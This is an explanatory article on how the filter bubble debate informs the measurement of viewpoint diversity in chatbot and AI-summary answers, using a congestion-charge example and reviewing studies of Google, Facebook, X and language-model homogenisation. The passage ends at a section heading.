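# Measuring viewpoint diversity in generative answers: lessons from the filter bubble debate

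## What was the filter bubble, and what is the worry about generative answers?

Viewpoint diversity is the range of positions, and of reasons for them, that a person meets on a contested question. For most of the web's history, someone who typed such a question into a search engine got a list of links and picked from it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the AI summaries now on Google and Bing results pages, instead give a generative answer, which is a text that an AI system writes in reply to a question, with or without searching the web first. How many views the reader meets then depends largely on what that one text includes. Researchers spent much of the 2010s studying an earlier version of this problem, the "filter bubble", and the worry about generative answers draws a good deal on that earlier debate.

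Generative answers already reach most Americans, mainly through search. In an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of US adults said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who said they see them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59%, though part of that rise may only mean that people notice the summaries more. Far fewer Americans get news from chatbots. Only 15% do so at least sometimes, up from 9%, and 65% never do (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

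### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

News edited for a single reader was originally presented as a benefit. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, described it in his 1995 book *Being Digital*, passages of which are in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet. He used the name "The Daily Me" for a newspaper that carried only what its one subscriber wanted. He imagined a knob on the screen for turning personalisation up or down, and a slider for moving the coverage of public affairs from left to right. He also thought readers would sometimes want less personalisation, and might prefer "The Daily Us" on a Sunday afternoon, full of things they had not known would interest them. In another passage in the database, a software agent reads every newspaper and newswire, catches every broadcast, and constructs a personalised summary in an edition of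 one. This agent is closer to a present-day chatbot than to anything on the web of 1995.

In *Democracy and the Internet*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) treated the Daily Me as a problem for democracy. He argued that free expression in a mixed society has two requirements that unlimited consumer choice will not meet. People should come across material they would not have chosen in advance, and most citizens should have some experiences in common. City newspapers and the evening news had met both requirements, because people came across several other stories on the way to the one they wanted. Sunstein expected people with complete control to seek out the like-minded, and cited research on group polarisation showing that people who already lean one way tend to lean further after discussing a matter together. In his account, individuals do most of the filtering. Several of the services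 he listed asked customers to state what they wanted to see, although the TiVo television recorder also learned its owner's tastes, which made it closer to the services that followed.

Eli Pariser, an internet activist and board president of the campaign group MoveOn.org, attributed the filtering to software rather than to the person. In an interview, *The Filter Bubble* (The Marginalian, 2011), he traced the idea to a Google blog post announcing personalised search for everyone. He tried the same search as a friend and got almost entirely different results. *Eli Pariser on the future of the Internet* (Parramore, 2010) records his best-known example, in which two friends searched Google for "BP" in the spring of 2010. One got links about investing in the company, and the other got information about its oil spill. Pariser reasoned that if Google, Yahoo and Facebook all personalised in this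 way, each person would see very different information from anyone else, and a person with a political position would not learn about the opposing one.

In Pariser's account, a site records what a person clicks on and what similar people have liked, predicts what that person will click on next, shows it, and uses the result to improve later predictions. Companies do this because relevant content keeps people on the site and sells advertising. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser wrote that these prediction engines together create "a unique universe of information for each of us". He granted that people have always preferred media that suit them, but argued that the filter bubble differed in three ways. Each person is alone in it, while even a golf channel has other viewers. It is invisible, because Google does not tell people who it thinks they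 are. People also do not choose to enter it, whereas someone who chooses Fox News knows roughly what its editors will leave out.

Pariser's examples support only part of his thesis. In The Diane Rehm Show's *Eli Pariser* (2011), a radio interview, he described a second pair of friends who searched for "Egypt" during the protests there. One got news of the protests and the other got travel sites. But he said these two had similar politics, were about the same age and both lived in the New York area. Their results differed in topic, as in the BP example, and neither comparison shows Google hiding an opposing opinion from anyone. Pariser also said that searches about vaccines and autism tend to return the searcher's existing view. That example would fit the thesis, but he offered no comparison to support it.

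Writers often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" as if they were the same thing. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review, separates them by cause. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own and seldom meet a rebuttal, whatever brought them there. Someone who chooses to get all their news, in print, on air and online, from outlets on one political side is in one. A filter bubble is the narrower case in which personalising algorithms do the work without any active choice by the person. The distinction has a practical consequence for measurement. Data from a single platform cannot show that anyone lives in an echo chamber, because a person with a one-sided Twitter feed may watch the BBC every evening. The same holds for a single chatbot. (The evidence for filter bubbles themselves proved weak, and the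 Reuters Institute review found no support for the hypothesis.)

### Topic, source, stance, claim and viewpoint

The BP and Egypt searches show how easily one kind of difference can be mistaken for another. To distinguish them, suppose that a resident asks a chatbot, "Should the city introduce a congestion charge?" (a fee for driving into the centre at busy times), and that the public debate contains five viewpoints.

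| Viewpoint | Stance on the charge |
|---|---|
| A. Yes, it cuts traffic and pollution | For |
| B. Yes, if the money funds public transport | For, on a condition |
| C. No, it burdens poorer drivers | Against |
| D. No, it hurts shops | Against |
| E. Close streets to through traffic instead | Against, in favour of another measure |

All five viewpoints share a topic, the congestion charge. A source is a publisher or document that an answer draws on, such as the city's transport department or a shopkeepers' association. A stance is a position (for, against or neutral) on a stated proposition, here "the city should introduce a congestion charge". A claim is a single statement about the world, such as "traffic in the centre fell in the year after the charge began".

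A viewpoint is a position on the question together with the main reason for it. C and D are therefore different viewpoints, even though they share a stance. A discount for low earners might win over someone who holds C but would do little for someone who holds D. A researcher who counted only stances, with three labels available, would probably file E under "against", grouping it with the objections to charging drivers, although the people who hold E may want fewer cars in the centre just as much as those who hold A.

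An answer might cite ten sources: the transport department, two newspapers, a university study of air quality, a public health agency, an environmental charity, an engineering consultancy, an encyclopaedia and the websites of two other cities that have a charge. It might take ten claims from them, such as that traffic fell, buses ran faster and nitrogen dioxide declined. If all ten claims support viewpoint A, the answer contains only one stance and one viewpoint, and the resident who reads it sees only a fifth of the debate.

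The number of sources an answer cites is a poor guide to the number of viewpoints it contains. Adding the shopkeepers' association as an eleventh source may not add a viewpoint. If the association's published case against the charge opens with the official traffic figures, the answer may cite it only for those figures. Conversely, a single document, such as the city's summary of a public consultation, could supply all five viewpoints.

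Stance is a better guide, but still a rough one. An answer in the familiar form "supporters point to cleaner air, while critics worry about the cost to poorer drivers" looks balanced because it has one argument on each side, but it includes only A and C and leaves out B, D and E.

### How a generative answer comes about, and where a view can drop out

An answer takes shape in several stages, some of them months before anyone asks the question.

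1. The developer trains a language model on a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next piece of a text from what comes before. Arguments that appear often, in many wordings, leave a stronger trace than rare ones. If thousands of pages make the case for A and only a few planning blogs make the case for E, the model will seldom produce E unless something in the question calls for it.

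2. The developer trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. People supply some of these ratings and other AI models supply many of them, often by reference to written rules. This stage turns a predictor of text into something that replies helpfully. It can also favour a certain kind of reply. If raters prefer short and even-handed answers, one argument for and one against may become the habitual form, and a conditional view like B or an alternative like E has no natural place in it.

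3. When the question arrives, the system decides whether to search the web. Without a search, the answer can draw only on what training left in the model and on whatever else is in front of it, such as the developer's standing instructions or earlier parts of the conversation. A viewpoint that entered the local debate last month will be missing.

4. If the system does search, it usually writes its own search queries and then selects among the results. Both steps narrow the range. "Congestion charge benefits" and "congestion charge effect on shops" bring back different pages. From the pages that come back, the system keeps a limited number of passages, typically those that rank highly and match the query closely. An article on closing streets to through traffic may never mention a congestion charge at all, so E is at a particular disadvantage here.

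5. The model writes one text, a small piece at a time, from the question and the selected passages. Space is short. The passages may contain B and D, and the finished paragraph may still omit them or fold them into a phrase like "some residents have concerns". Most systems also include some randomness in the choice of words, so the same question can produce D on one occasion and not on the next.

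The finished text alone does not show at which stage a view was lost. If E is absent, the model may have rarely encountered it, the search may have missed it, or the writing may have cut it. An outside researcher can partly narrow this down by reading the pages the answer cites. If D is in those pages but not in the answer, it was lost in the writing. If no cited page contains D, it was probably lost in the search or the selection, but the researcher usually cannot see which pages the system found and discarded.

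### The same narrow answer for everyone

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) describe the change from links to answers as a move from navigation, in which people choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, in which they read "a singular answer delivered in one voice". Pariser feared fragmentation, in which different people see different things, each of them narrow. The worry about generative answers is mainly homogenisation, in which millions of people put a question to a few systems and may all get the same narrow synthesis. Some researchers have begun to write about "answer bubbles".

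Suppose that a thousand residents ask about the congestion charge.

| What the residents get | Viewpoints each resident meets | Viewpoints that reach the city as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Five groups of 200, each shown a different single viewpoint | 1 | 5 |
| Everyone gets viewpoint A | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone gets "supporters say A, critics say C" | 2 | 2 |
| Everyone gets an answer with all five | 5 | 5 |

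The top row is an extreme filter bubble, and the second row is the extreme case of the worry about generative answers. A researcher who looked only at what each resident saw would score the two the same, but they differ in which viewpoints reach the city as a whole. In the filter bubble, B and E still have an audience, and residents can learn of them by talking to one another. When everyone gets A, nobody hears of B or E from the system. The bottom row shows that sameness by itself is not the problem, because a thousand residents can get identical answers and still each see all five viewpoints.

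A personalised feed, as Sunstein and Pariser imagined it, fails both of Sunstein's requirements because it offers neither unchosen views nor a common experience. A uniform synthesis does give people a common experience, and it may even give them one argument they would not have looked for, but it can leave out the rest of the range. Of Pariser's three features, it removes the solitude but not the invisibility, because a reader who has never heard of E cannot tell that E is missing. The lack of choice also partly remains, since a person decides to open a chatbot but an AI summary appears on a results page whether or not anyone asked for it.

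The worry is justified only if three conditions hold. The same viewpoints must be missing across repeated answers and competing systems, because any one short text leaves something out. People must rely on the answers without finding the missing viewpoints elsewhere. And the answers must be narrower than whatever they replaced, since ten links can also all lead to the same viewpoint.

Some early evidence bears on the last two points. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries, and compared Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary results. The AI text had lower "response variety", a measure of how much distinct information the results contain, in every category of query, and it linked less often to little-visited websites. They also cite a July 2025 Pew analysis in which people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits where an AI summary appeared,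 compared with 15% where none did. Both findings are consistent with the worry but don't settle it. Aral and colleagues drew their queries from general collections that included shopping and Covid searches, so few may have been contested questions like the congestion charge, and less varied information does not necessarily mean fewer viewpoints. The gap in clicks may partly reflect the kinds of question that trigger a summary. Google has also kept changing the system since 2025.

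The older fear also still applies. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could build the shop owner's answer around D and the cyclist's around E. This would be Negroponte's edition of one, with the software setting the slider.

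## Why did most studies find weaker filter bubbles than feared?

Pariser's fear would come true only if algorithms heavily tailored what each person saw, the tailoring removed opposing views and not just irrelevant topics, and the narrower selection changed what people thought. Researchers tested each of these steps, mostly on Google and Facebook and mostly in the United States, and usually found an effect that was small or too small to detect. In *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (2016), Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues reviewed the early studies and concluded that no empirical evidence justified strong worries. The media scholar Axel Bruns went further in *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019), arguing that "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" were vague metaphors that drew attention away from polarisation itself. In 2022, the Reuters Institute reviewers knew of no comparable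 study in which algorithmic ranking had led to echo chambers.

These conclusions have held up fairly well for the average user, but they fit small, heavily partisan groups less well. Two experiments published in 2025 and 2026 also found that a feed's ranking can shift political attitudes or feelings.

### Google personalised less than Pariser supposed

Two people who type the same query may get different results even without personalisation. Google keeps updating its index, its data centres hold slightly different versions of it, and the company tests changes on some users. Pariser's comparisons between pairs of friends could not separate these effects from personalisation.

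In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013) separated personalisation from random variation in search results. In the autumn of 2012 they paid 200 people with Google accounts to run 80 searches each. Whenever a participant searched, two new accounts with almost no history ran the same query at the same moment. The two new accounts sometimes got different results, so the researchers used those differences to measure noise and counted only differences beyond that level as personalisation. On average, 11.7% of results differed because of personalisation, with fewer differences at the top of the page than at the bottom. The ten most personalised queries included "Greece" and "human rights", but also "gap", "home depot" and "pottery barn". Many of the differences, such as a link to the nearest branch of a shop, were due to location.

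The researchers then tested what triggered personalisation. They created accounts that differed in only one respect, ran 120 queries from each account every day for a week, and compared the results. The account holder's stated age and gender made no measurable difference. Neither did the browser, past searches and clicks, or the websites the account had visited. Only location and being logged in to Google mattered. A change of location typically replaced about one result on the page, while logging in mostly changed the order. A search could also affect the results of later searches for up to ten minutes, so someone who looked up Hawaii and then a clothing chain got pages about the chain in Hawaii.

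These estimates are probably low. The 200 participants had to use an unencrypted version of Google that switched off some kinds of personalisation, so 11.7% is a lower bound. The invented accounts had only a few days of history, while a real user has years. It is also hard to say whether 11.7% is a lot because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues pointed out, there was no benchmark. Still, the results don't fit well with the claim that Google infers a searcher's politics from past clicks and hides opposing views.

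Google has given a similar account of its own product. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that promotes itself as not personalising results, later published a study in which it accused Google of perpetuating the filter bubble. According to Search Engine Land, Google's Danny Sullivan replied that personalisation was very limited and that results differ because of location, language, platform and timing. Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer.

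News websites personalised even less than Google did. In 2016, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues wrote that personalisation on these sites was still in its infancy. They also doubted that companies could predict people's interests well, since people clicked on only about 0.1% to 0.5% of the adverts targeted at them, though they granted that distrust of adverts might explain the low rate. They limited their reassurance to the technology of the time, and wrote that problems for democracy could arise if personalisation improved and personalised news became people's main source of information.

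### People narrowed their own news more than ranking did

Even a small amount of personalisation could matter if it followed party lines. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, tested this with a browser extension that saved the Google results on volunteers' screens during the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons. They had search results from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. (The figures in the version that *Nature* published in 2023 were 275 and 418, according to Northeastern University.)

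The researchers scored each news website from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). They then compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

| Gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in the results Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they went to from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
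| All news sites they visited, by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap of 0.037 is only slightly wider than the one between The Washington Post and The New York Times, while the gap of 0.134 is as wide as the one between Fox News and Breitbart. Participants' demographic characteristics and the words they typed largely explained even the small difference in what Google showed. Different queries return different pages even when Google has no information about the people who typed them.

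Robertson and colleagues scored whole websites, which is an important weakness for studying viewpoints. A conservative column in The New York Times got the same score as the rest of the newspaper. If Google had shown Democrats and Republicans different articles from the same newspapers, this method would have missed it. The extension also ran only on desktop computers and saved only the first page of results.

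Facebook researchers had reported a similar pattern in 2015. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015) summarised their paper, published in *Science* the same month, on US users who stated their politics on their profiles. They identified about 226,000 "hard news" articles (politics, world affairs and the economy) and used the politics of the people who shared each one to judge whether it appealed mainly to liberals or to conservatives. An article was "cross-cutting" for a user if it appealed mainly to the other side. The researchers could then track how the share of cross-cutting news changed from one stage to the next.

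| Share of hard news that was cross-cutting | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If they got news from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by their friends | 23% | 34% |
| Shown in their News Feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

For liberals, the choice of friends accounts for most of the narrowing. Ranking reduced the share of cross-cutting stories by about one percentage point for each group. It made liberals 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than an agreeable one that their friends had shared, and conservatives 5% less likely. Liberals were then 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than an agreeable one, and conservatives 17% less likely. Clicking choices therefore narrowed conservatives' news much more than ranking did, but ranking had the slightly larger effect for liberals. The study's general conclusion, that people's choices matter more than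 the algorithm, holds for both groups only if those choices include the choice of friends.

The paper drew heavy criticism within hours. The communication scholar Christian Sandvig (2015), in *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study*, worked out from its appendices that the 10.1 million people in the study were about 4% of Facebook's US users. Only 9% of users gave a political affiliation, and the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those affiliations. They also limited the sample to people who logged in at least four days a week and had interacted with at least one hard news link. People who announce their politics on Facebook probably read political news differently from everyone else. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, objected that readers could easily miss how the sample was selected.

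Sandvig also objected that users' choices can't be weighed against the algorithm as if the two were alternatives, because users choose from what the ranking has already filtered, and their choices in turn shape the ranking. By his reading of the appendices, a link at the top of the feed was 10–15% more likely to get a click than the same link in fortieth place. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in *Noema* that in August 2014 Facebook filled her feed with the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt, while her friends' many posts about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, reached her only on Twitter.

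Because of the sampling objection, we can't apply these percentages to Facebook users in general. Researchers can still measure what each of two successive filters removes, despite the objection about sequence, but they can't tell from these data what people would have clicked on in an unranked feed. Some of what looks like choice may be an effect of position. Both sides accepted that the ranking modestly reduced cross-cutting news.

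### Search and social media added sources people would not have sought out

Facebook's ranking narrowed what people saw of the posts their friends had shared. This doesn't show whether people who use Facebook or Google get narrower news than they would by going straight to their favourite news sites. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) compared these routes using the browsing histories of 50,000 regular readers of online news in the United States between March and May 2013.

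Flaxman and colleagues gave each news outlet a "conservative share", the estimated fraction of its readers who voted Republican in the most recent presidential election. Among the twenty most popular outlets, this share ranged from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for Newsmax. Each reader had a typical score, μ, based on the outlets they read. The study defined segregation as the typical distance between the scores of two randomly chosen readers, √E[(μᵢ − μⱼ)²], which in their statistical model equals √2 times the standard deviation of μ. Overall segregation was 0.11, the distance between ABC News and Fox News.

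For ordinary news reports, the route people took made little difference to segregation, which was 0.11 for direct visits to news sites and 0.12 for visits through social media or search. For opinion pieces, it was 0.13 for direct visits, 0.17 for social media and 0.20 for search. Pariser would have predicted these larger differences, but Flaxman and colleagues could not tell how much of them came from personalisation, from the wording of queries ("obamacare" versus "health care reform") or from people who saw identical results and picked the outlets that shared their politics.

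But the same two routes also brought readers more news from the other side. Both effects can occur together because people who visit news sites directly tend to return to the same ones. In this sample, 78% of readers got most of their news from a single publication. Someone who reads only one mainstream newspaper stays ideologically close to other readers of mainstream newspapers, but seldom sees news from the other side. Search and social media lead that reader to more outlets, some further out on the reader's own side and some on the other side.

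Even on the routes where they were more common, articles from the opposite side made up less than 20% of partisan reading, and less than 5% for readers away from the political centre.

The Reuters Institute reviewers found the same broadening in studies from several countries and described two ways it happens. In "automated serendipity", a search engine shows people an article from an outlet they would not normally visit. In "incidental exposure", people come across news on a social media site they opened for another reason. Both matter most for people with little interest in news, who would otherwise see hardly any. The baseline was also low, since the median person in the UK used two news sources a week offline and only one online.

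The reviewers counted Flaxman and colleagues among the studies that contradict the filter bubble hypothesis, but only some of that study's findings do. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using different baselines. Facebook's feed was slightly narrower than what a user's friends had shared, but still broader than what many users would have looked for on their own.

As with the sources that an answer cites, an additional outlet is also no guarantee of an additional viewpoint.

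### Most people follow little political news, and a few follow mostly one side

Most people see little political content online, which leaves little for a political filter bubble to filter. Flaxman and colleagues started with 1.2 million people, of whom only 14% read at least ten substantive news articles in three months and only 4% also read at least two opinion pieces. About one in 300 clicks out of Facebook went to a substantive news story. In the UK, the Reuters Institute reviewers estimated that news accounts for around 3% to 6% of time spent online, and about a quarter of internet users read no online news in a given week.

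The best data on Facebook come from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with Meta and had figures for every active adult user in the United States in the summer of 2020. Political content made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%. These data avoid the 2015 study's sampling problem because the researchers used software to estimate each user's political leaning, whether or not the user had stated one.

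They also show that the median user got 50.4% of all content from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and only 14.7% from the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. Much of the content from the user's own side was presumably family news and holiday photographs. Still, 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of everything they saw from like-minded sources, and for political content alone the share of users was 29%.

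A feed is only part of what a person reads and watches. Studies that look across all the outlets people use have found smaller groups in echo chambers. The Reuters Institute reviewers cite estimates that 6% to 8% of the UK public live in partisan online news echo chambers. A 2020 survey of seven countries found that about 2% of people in the UK used only left-leaning sources and 5% used only right-leaning ones. In most of the other countries, the two groups together made up around 5%. The United States was the exception, at more than 10%. In all seven countries, far more people regularly read no online news at all.

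A figure of 6% to 8% is far from Pariser's universe for each person, but in a country the size of the UK it is several million people, and they may be among the most politically active. Averages can hide such groups. In the 2020 data of Robertson and colleagues, about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of all visits to unreliable news sites. Another paper from the 2020 Facebook project, on political news, found strong segregation between liberal and conservative audiences. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with the political scientist Andy Guess, summarises this finding as some conservative users being in a bubble.

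Strong partisans choose partisan sources, and did so before feeds existed, so a partisan news diet doesn't show that an algorithm produced it. No algorithm personalises Fox News or MSNBC for each viewer, yet *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) estimated that about 17% of Americans had a partisan-segregated news diet through television, compared with about 4% through online news.

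### Changing the feed for weeks or months seldom changed minds

The studies described so far measure what people saw or read. To learn whether a narrow feed changes political attitudes, researchers have to change the feed for some people and not for others, and until 2020 almost nobody outside the companies could do that. During that year's US election campaign, Meta let a group of academics run such experiments on consenting users. Meta could not block the results and did not pay the academics.

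In a study of 23,377 people, Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources in some users' feeds for three months, from late September to late December. Like-minded content fell to 36.2% of the feed in the treated group and stayed at 53.7% in the control group. The researchers then compared the two groups on eight measures they had fixed in advance, including how extreme people's views were, how much they disliked the other party and whether they believed false claims. They found no measurable difference on any of them, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 55th.

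The treatment did less to counter a filter bubble than it may appear. Content from the other political side rose only modestly, and most of the replacement came from sources with no clear leaning. People also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts that remained. The experiment therefore tested the effect of seeing less like-minded content, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if people saw much more content from the other side.

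In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first, also for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, as one would expect if the usual ranking narrows the feed. On both platforms they also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

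The finding about untrustworthy content was disputed. Around the election, Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking to slow false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues showed that these emergency measures reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. Readers could wrongly conclude from this finding that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. The criticism weakens the result on attitudes less, but it still affects what that result means. For part of the study, Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, and the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues covered the same weeks.

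Three months is also a short time to undo the effects of a feed that many participants had used for years. They already knew a lot about both candidates, and an election campaign reaches people through television, friends and family as well as Facebook. Most media effects on attitudes are small even under better conditions, as Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues noted in 2016. The experiment also changed feeds only for individual participants. Politicians and news outlets went on writing for the usual algorithm, so any effect it has on what they publish would have reached the treated and control groups alike.

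Researchers have also tested the effects of filter bubbles by creating them in experiments. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and altered versions of YouTube's recommendations. Across four experiments, nearly 9,000 people got either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on their policy views. This is evidence against the idea that a session of one-sided videos radicalises the ordinary viewer, but it doesn't show what a year of them would do.

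Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), worked without the company's cooperation. Their software reordered the feeds of 1,256 people in the browser for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, using a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. Showing people more or fewer of these posts changed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, which is a small effect, but from a short experiment. The researchers changed how much hostility people saw and did not try to change the range of viewpoints, so a feed could show no sign of a filter bubble and still make its readers angrier.

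The other experiment suggests why switching an algorithm off may do so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards more conservative positions, for example on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine. People who moved the other way did not shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If something similar happened on Facebook, the null result of Guess and colleagues in 2020 shows only that removing the algorithm did not reverse its influence within three months, not how much influence it had in the years before.

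Even so, Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in how much people disliked the other party, whereas the filter bubble Pariser feared should push liberals and conservatives apart. On average, the algorithm moved people in one direction, which is closer to the danger of one system giving everyone the same slant.

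## Which lessons of the debate carry over to generative answers?

Much of the disagreement about filter bubbles came from researchers measuring different things under the same name. This can easily happen with generative answers too, so the debate's lessons about measurement carry over fairly well. Its main finding, that algorithms personalised less than people feared, is much less useful here, because a system can give everyone the same narrow answer.

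### Definition and method went with the result

Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, compared 129 quantitative studies of echo chambers on social media. They counted 76 that supported the echo chamber hypothesis, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support. These counts seem to conflict with the weak effects researchers found on Google and Facebook.

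Differences in what the studies measured explain most of the conflict. In 85 of them, researchers analysed data from the platforms, usually as networks. They typically collected retweets or likes, mapped who interacted with whom, used an algorithm to find clusters, and checked whether the people in each cluster had similar politics. These researchers mostly defined an echo chamber by homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, and they usually found echo chambers. Another 20 studies were surveys, most of which asked about everything people read and watch, including newspapers and television. Survey researchers mostly defined an echo chamber by the range of content that reaches a person, and they tended to find mixed evidence or none.

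Both results can be true of the same person, who may retweet only political allies but also read opponents' posts. A retweet is usually an endorsement, so a retweet network is better evidence of whom people agree with than of what they see. Hartmann and colleagues also used the term "echo chamber" to include filter bubbles. Many of the 76 supporting studies show like-minded people clustering, which could happen whether or not an algorithm contributed.

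The 76 to 26 split is a poor guide to how common echo chambers are, because about two thirds of the studies used the kind of method most likely to find them. The review also can't show whether definition or method mattered more, because researchers who shared a definition usually used the same kind of method. Country may matter too, since research on the US and the UK supported the hypothesis more often than research on Germany, France or the Netherlands, and 54 of the studies included the US.

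### "Narrow" needs a definition and a baseline

A generative answer can be narrow because it leaves out viewpoints, a chatbot because it gives much the same answer every time, and a whole market because competing chatbots agree. Researchers can also count topics, sources, stances or viewpoints. Unless they decide which kind of narrowness to study and what to count before they measure, they are likely to get results that appear to contradict each other but are about different things.

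Narrowness is also measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can make an effect look much larger. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a 2025 paper in which Jiang and colleagues argued that language models converge on the same responses to open-ended prompts. Jiang and colleagues used cosine similarity, a score computed from numerical representations of two texts. It is close to 1 when the texts are very alike and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and their baseline was pairs of responses to different prompts, which typically score about 0.11.

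Any two responses to the same prompt will score above that baseline because they are about the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original paper passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

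Neither baseline shows whether models are narrower than people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with a group of human respondents. In 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than the answers of different people. This makes the worry about homogenisation more credible, though a shared writing style can also raise similarity scores. For AI summaries in search, the more relevant baseline is the page of links that people would otherwise have used.

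### What is available, shown, read and believed

A viewpoint passes through several stages before it can change anyone's mind, and evidence about one stage is weak evidence about the next. The congestion charge example shows how the range of viewpoints might shrink between stages.

| Stage | What might happen | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Pages the system could have found contain all five viewpoints, A to E | Search for the viewpoints independently |
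| Shown | The answer includes A, C and D | Save the answer |
| Read | The resident stops after the first paragraph, which has A and C | Track reading, or ask what the person remembers |
| Believed | The resident still supports the charge, as before | Randomly assign different answers and survey opinions afterwards |

When a person clicks on one of a page of links, the click is at least some evidence that they read something. People can read what they need in a generative answer without clicking, so a researcher has to decide whether an answer on the screen counts as read.

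*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at The Washington Post in which the gain in topic diversity for individual readers depended on counting displayed answers as consumed. In October and November 2024, 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website got either the usual list of articles or the same list with an AI answer above it. The researchers measured the effective number of topics, meaning the number of equally common topics that would give the same variety. When they counted both the answers displayed and the articles opened, the average reader's effective number of topics was 4.58 without AI answers and 5.55 with them. When they counted only the articles opened, they found no significant difference in how concentrated each reader's topics were. They also inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited, so a topic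 could count even if the answer barely mentioned it.

How reading affects belief is just as uncertain. Nearly a third of the studies in the review by Hartmann and colleagues linked echo chambers to polarisation, but most studies of that link were correlational, so people who were already polarised may have chosen like-minded company. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, seeing less like-minded content did not measurably change political attitudes. A resident who reads an answer containing only viewpoint A may already know the objections to it, while someone who reads all five viewpoints may be swayed by whichever comes first.

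### An average can hide the worst answers

An average can hide answers that leave out most viewpoints. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot 100 questions, each with five viewpoints, and the average answer contains four. Every answer might contain four, or 75 might contain all five and the other 25 only one, since (75 × 5 + 25 × 1) / 100 = 4. The second case is worse for anyone who asks one of those 25 questions, especially if they are the most contested ones. Averages posed the same problem in the filter bubble studies, where most people had fairly mixed news diets but a small partisan minority did not.

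The opposite mistake is to treat an extreme group as typical. Hartmann and colleagues warn that very active, ideological users are over-represented in social media data. An audit that used only famously divisive questions would have a similar bias.

Rare answers matter too. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, but there were 36 other comparisons. Average similarity can't distinguish this pattern from rewordings of a single idea. Likewise, it can't distinguish a chatbot that occasionally mentions viewpoint E from one that never does. A better prompt may be enough to get E from the first chatbot.

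### A test for personalisation misses a uniform narrow answer

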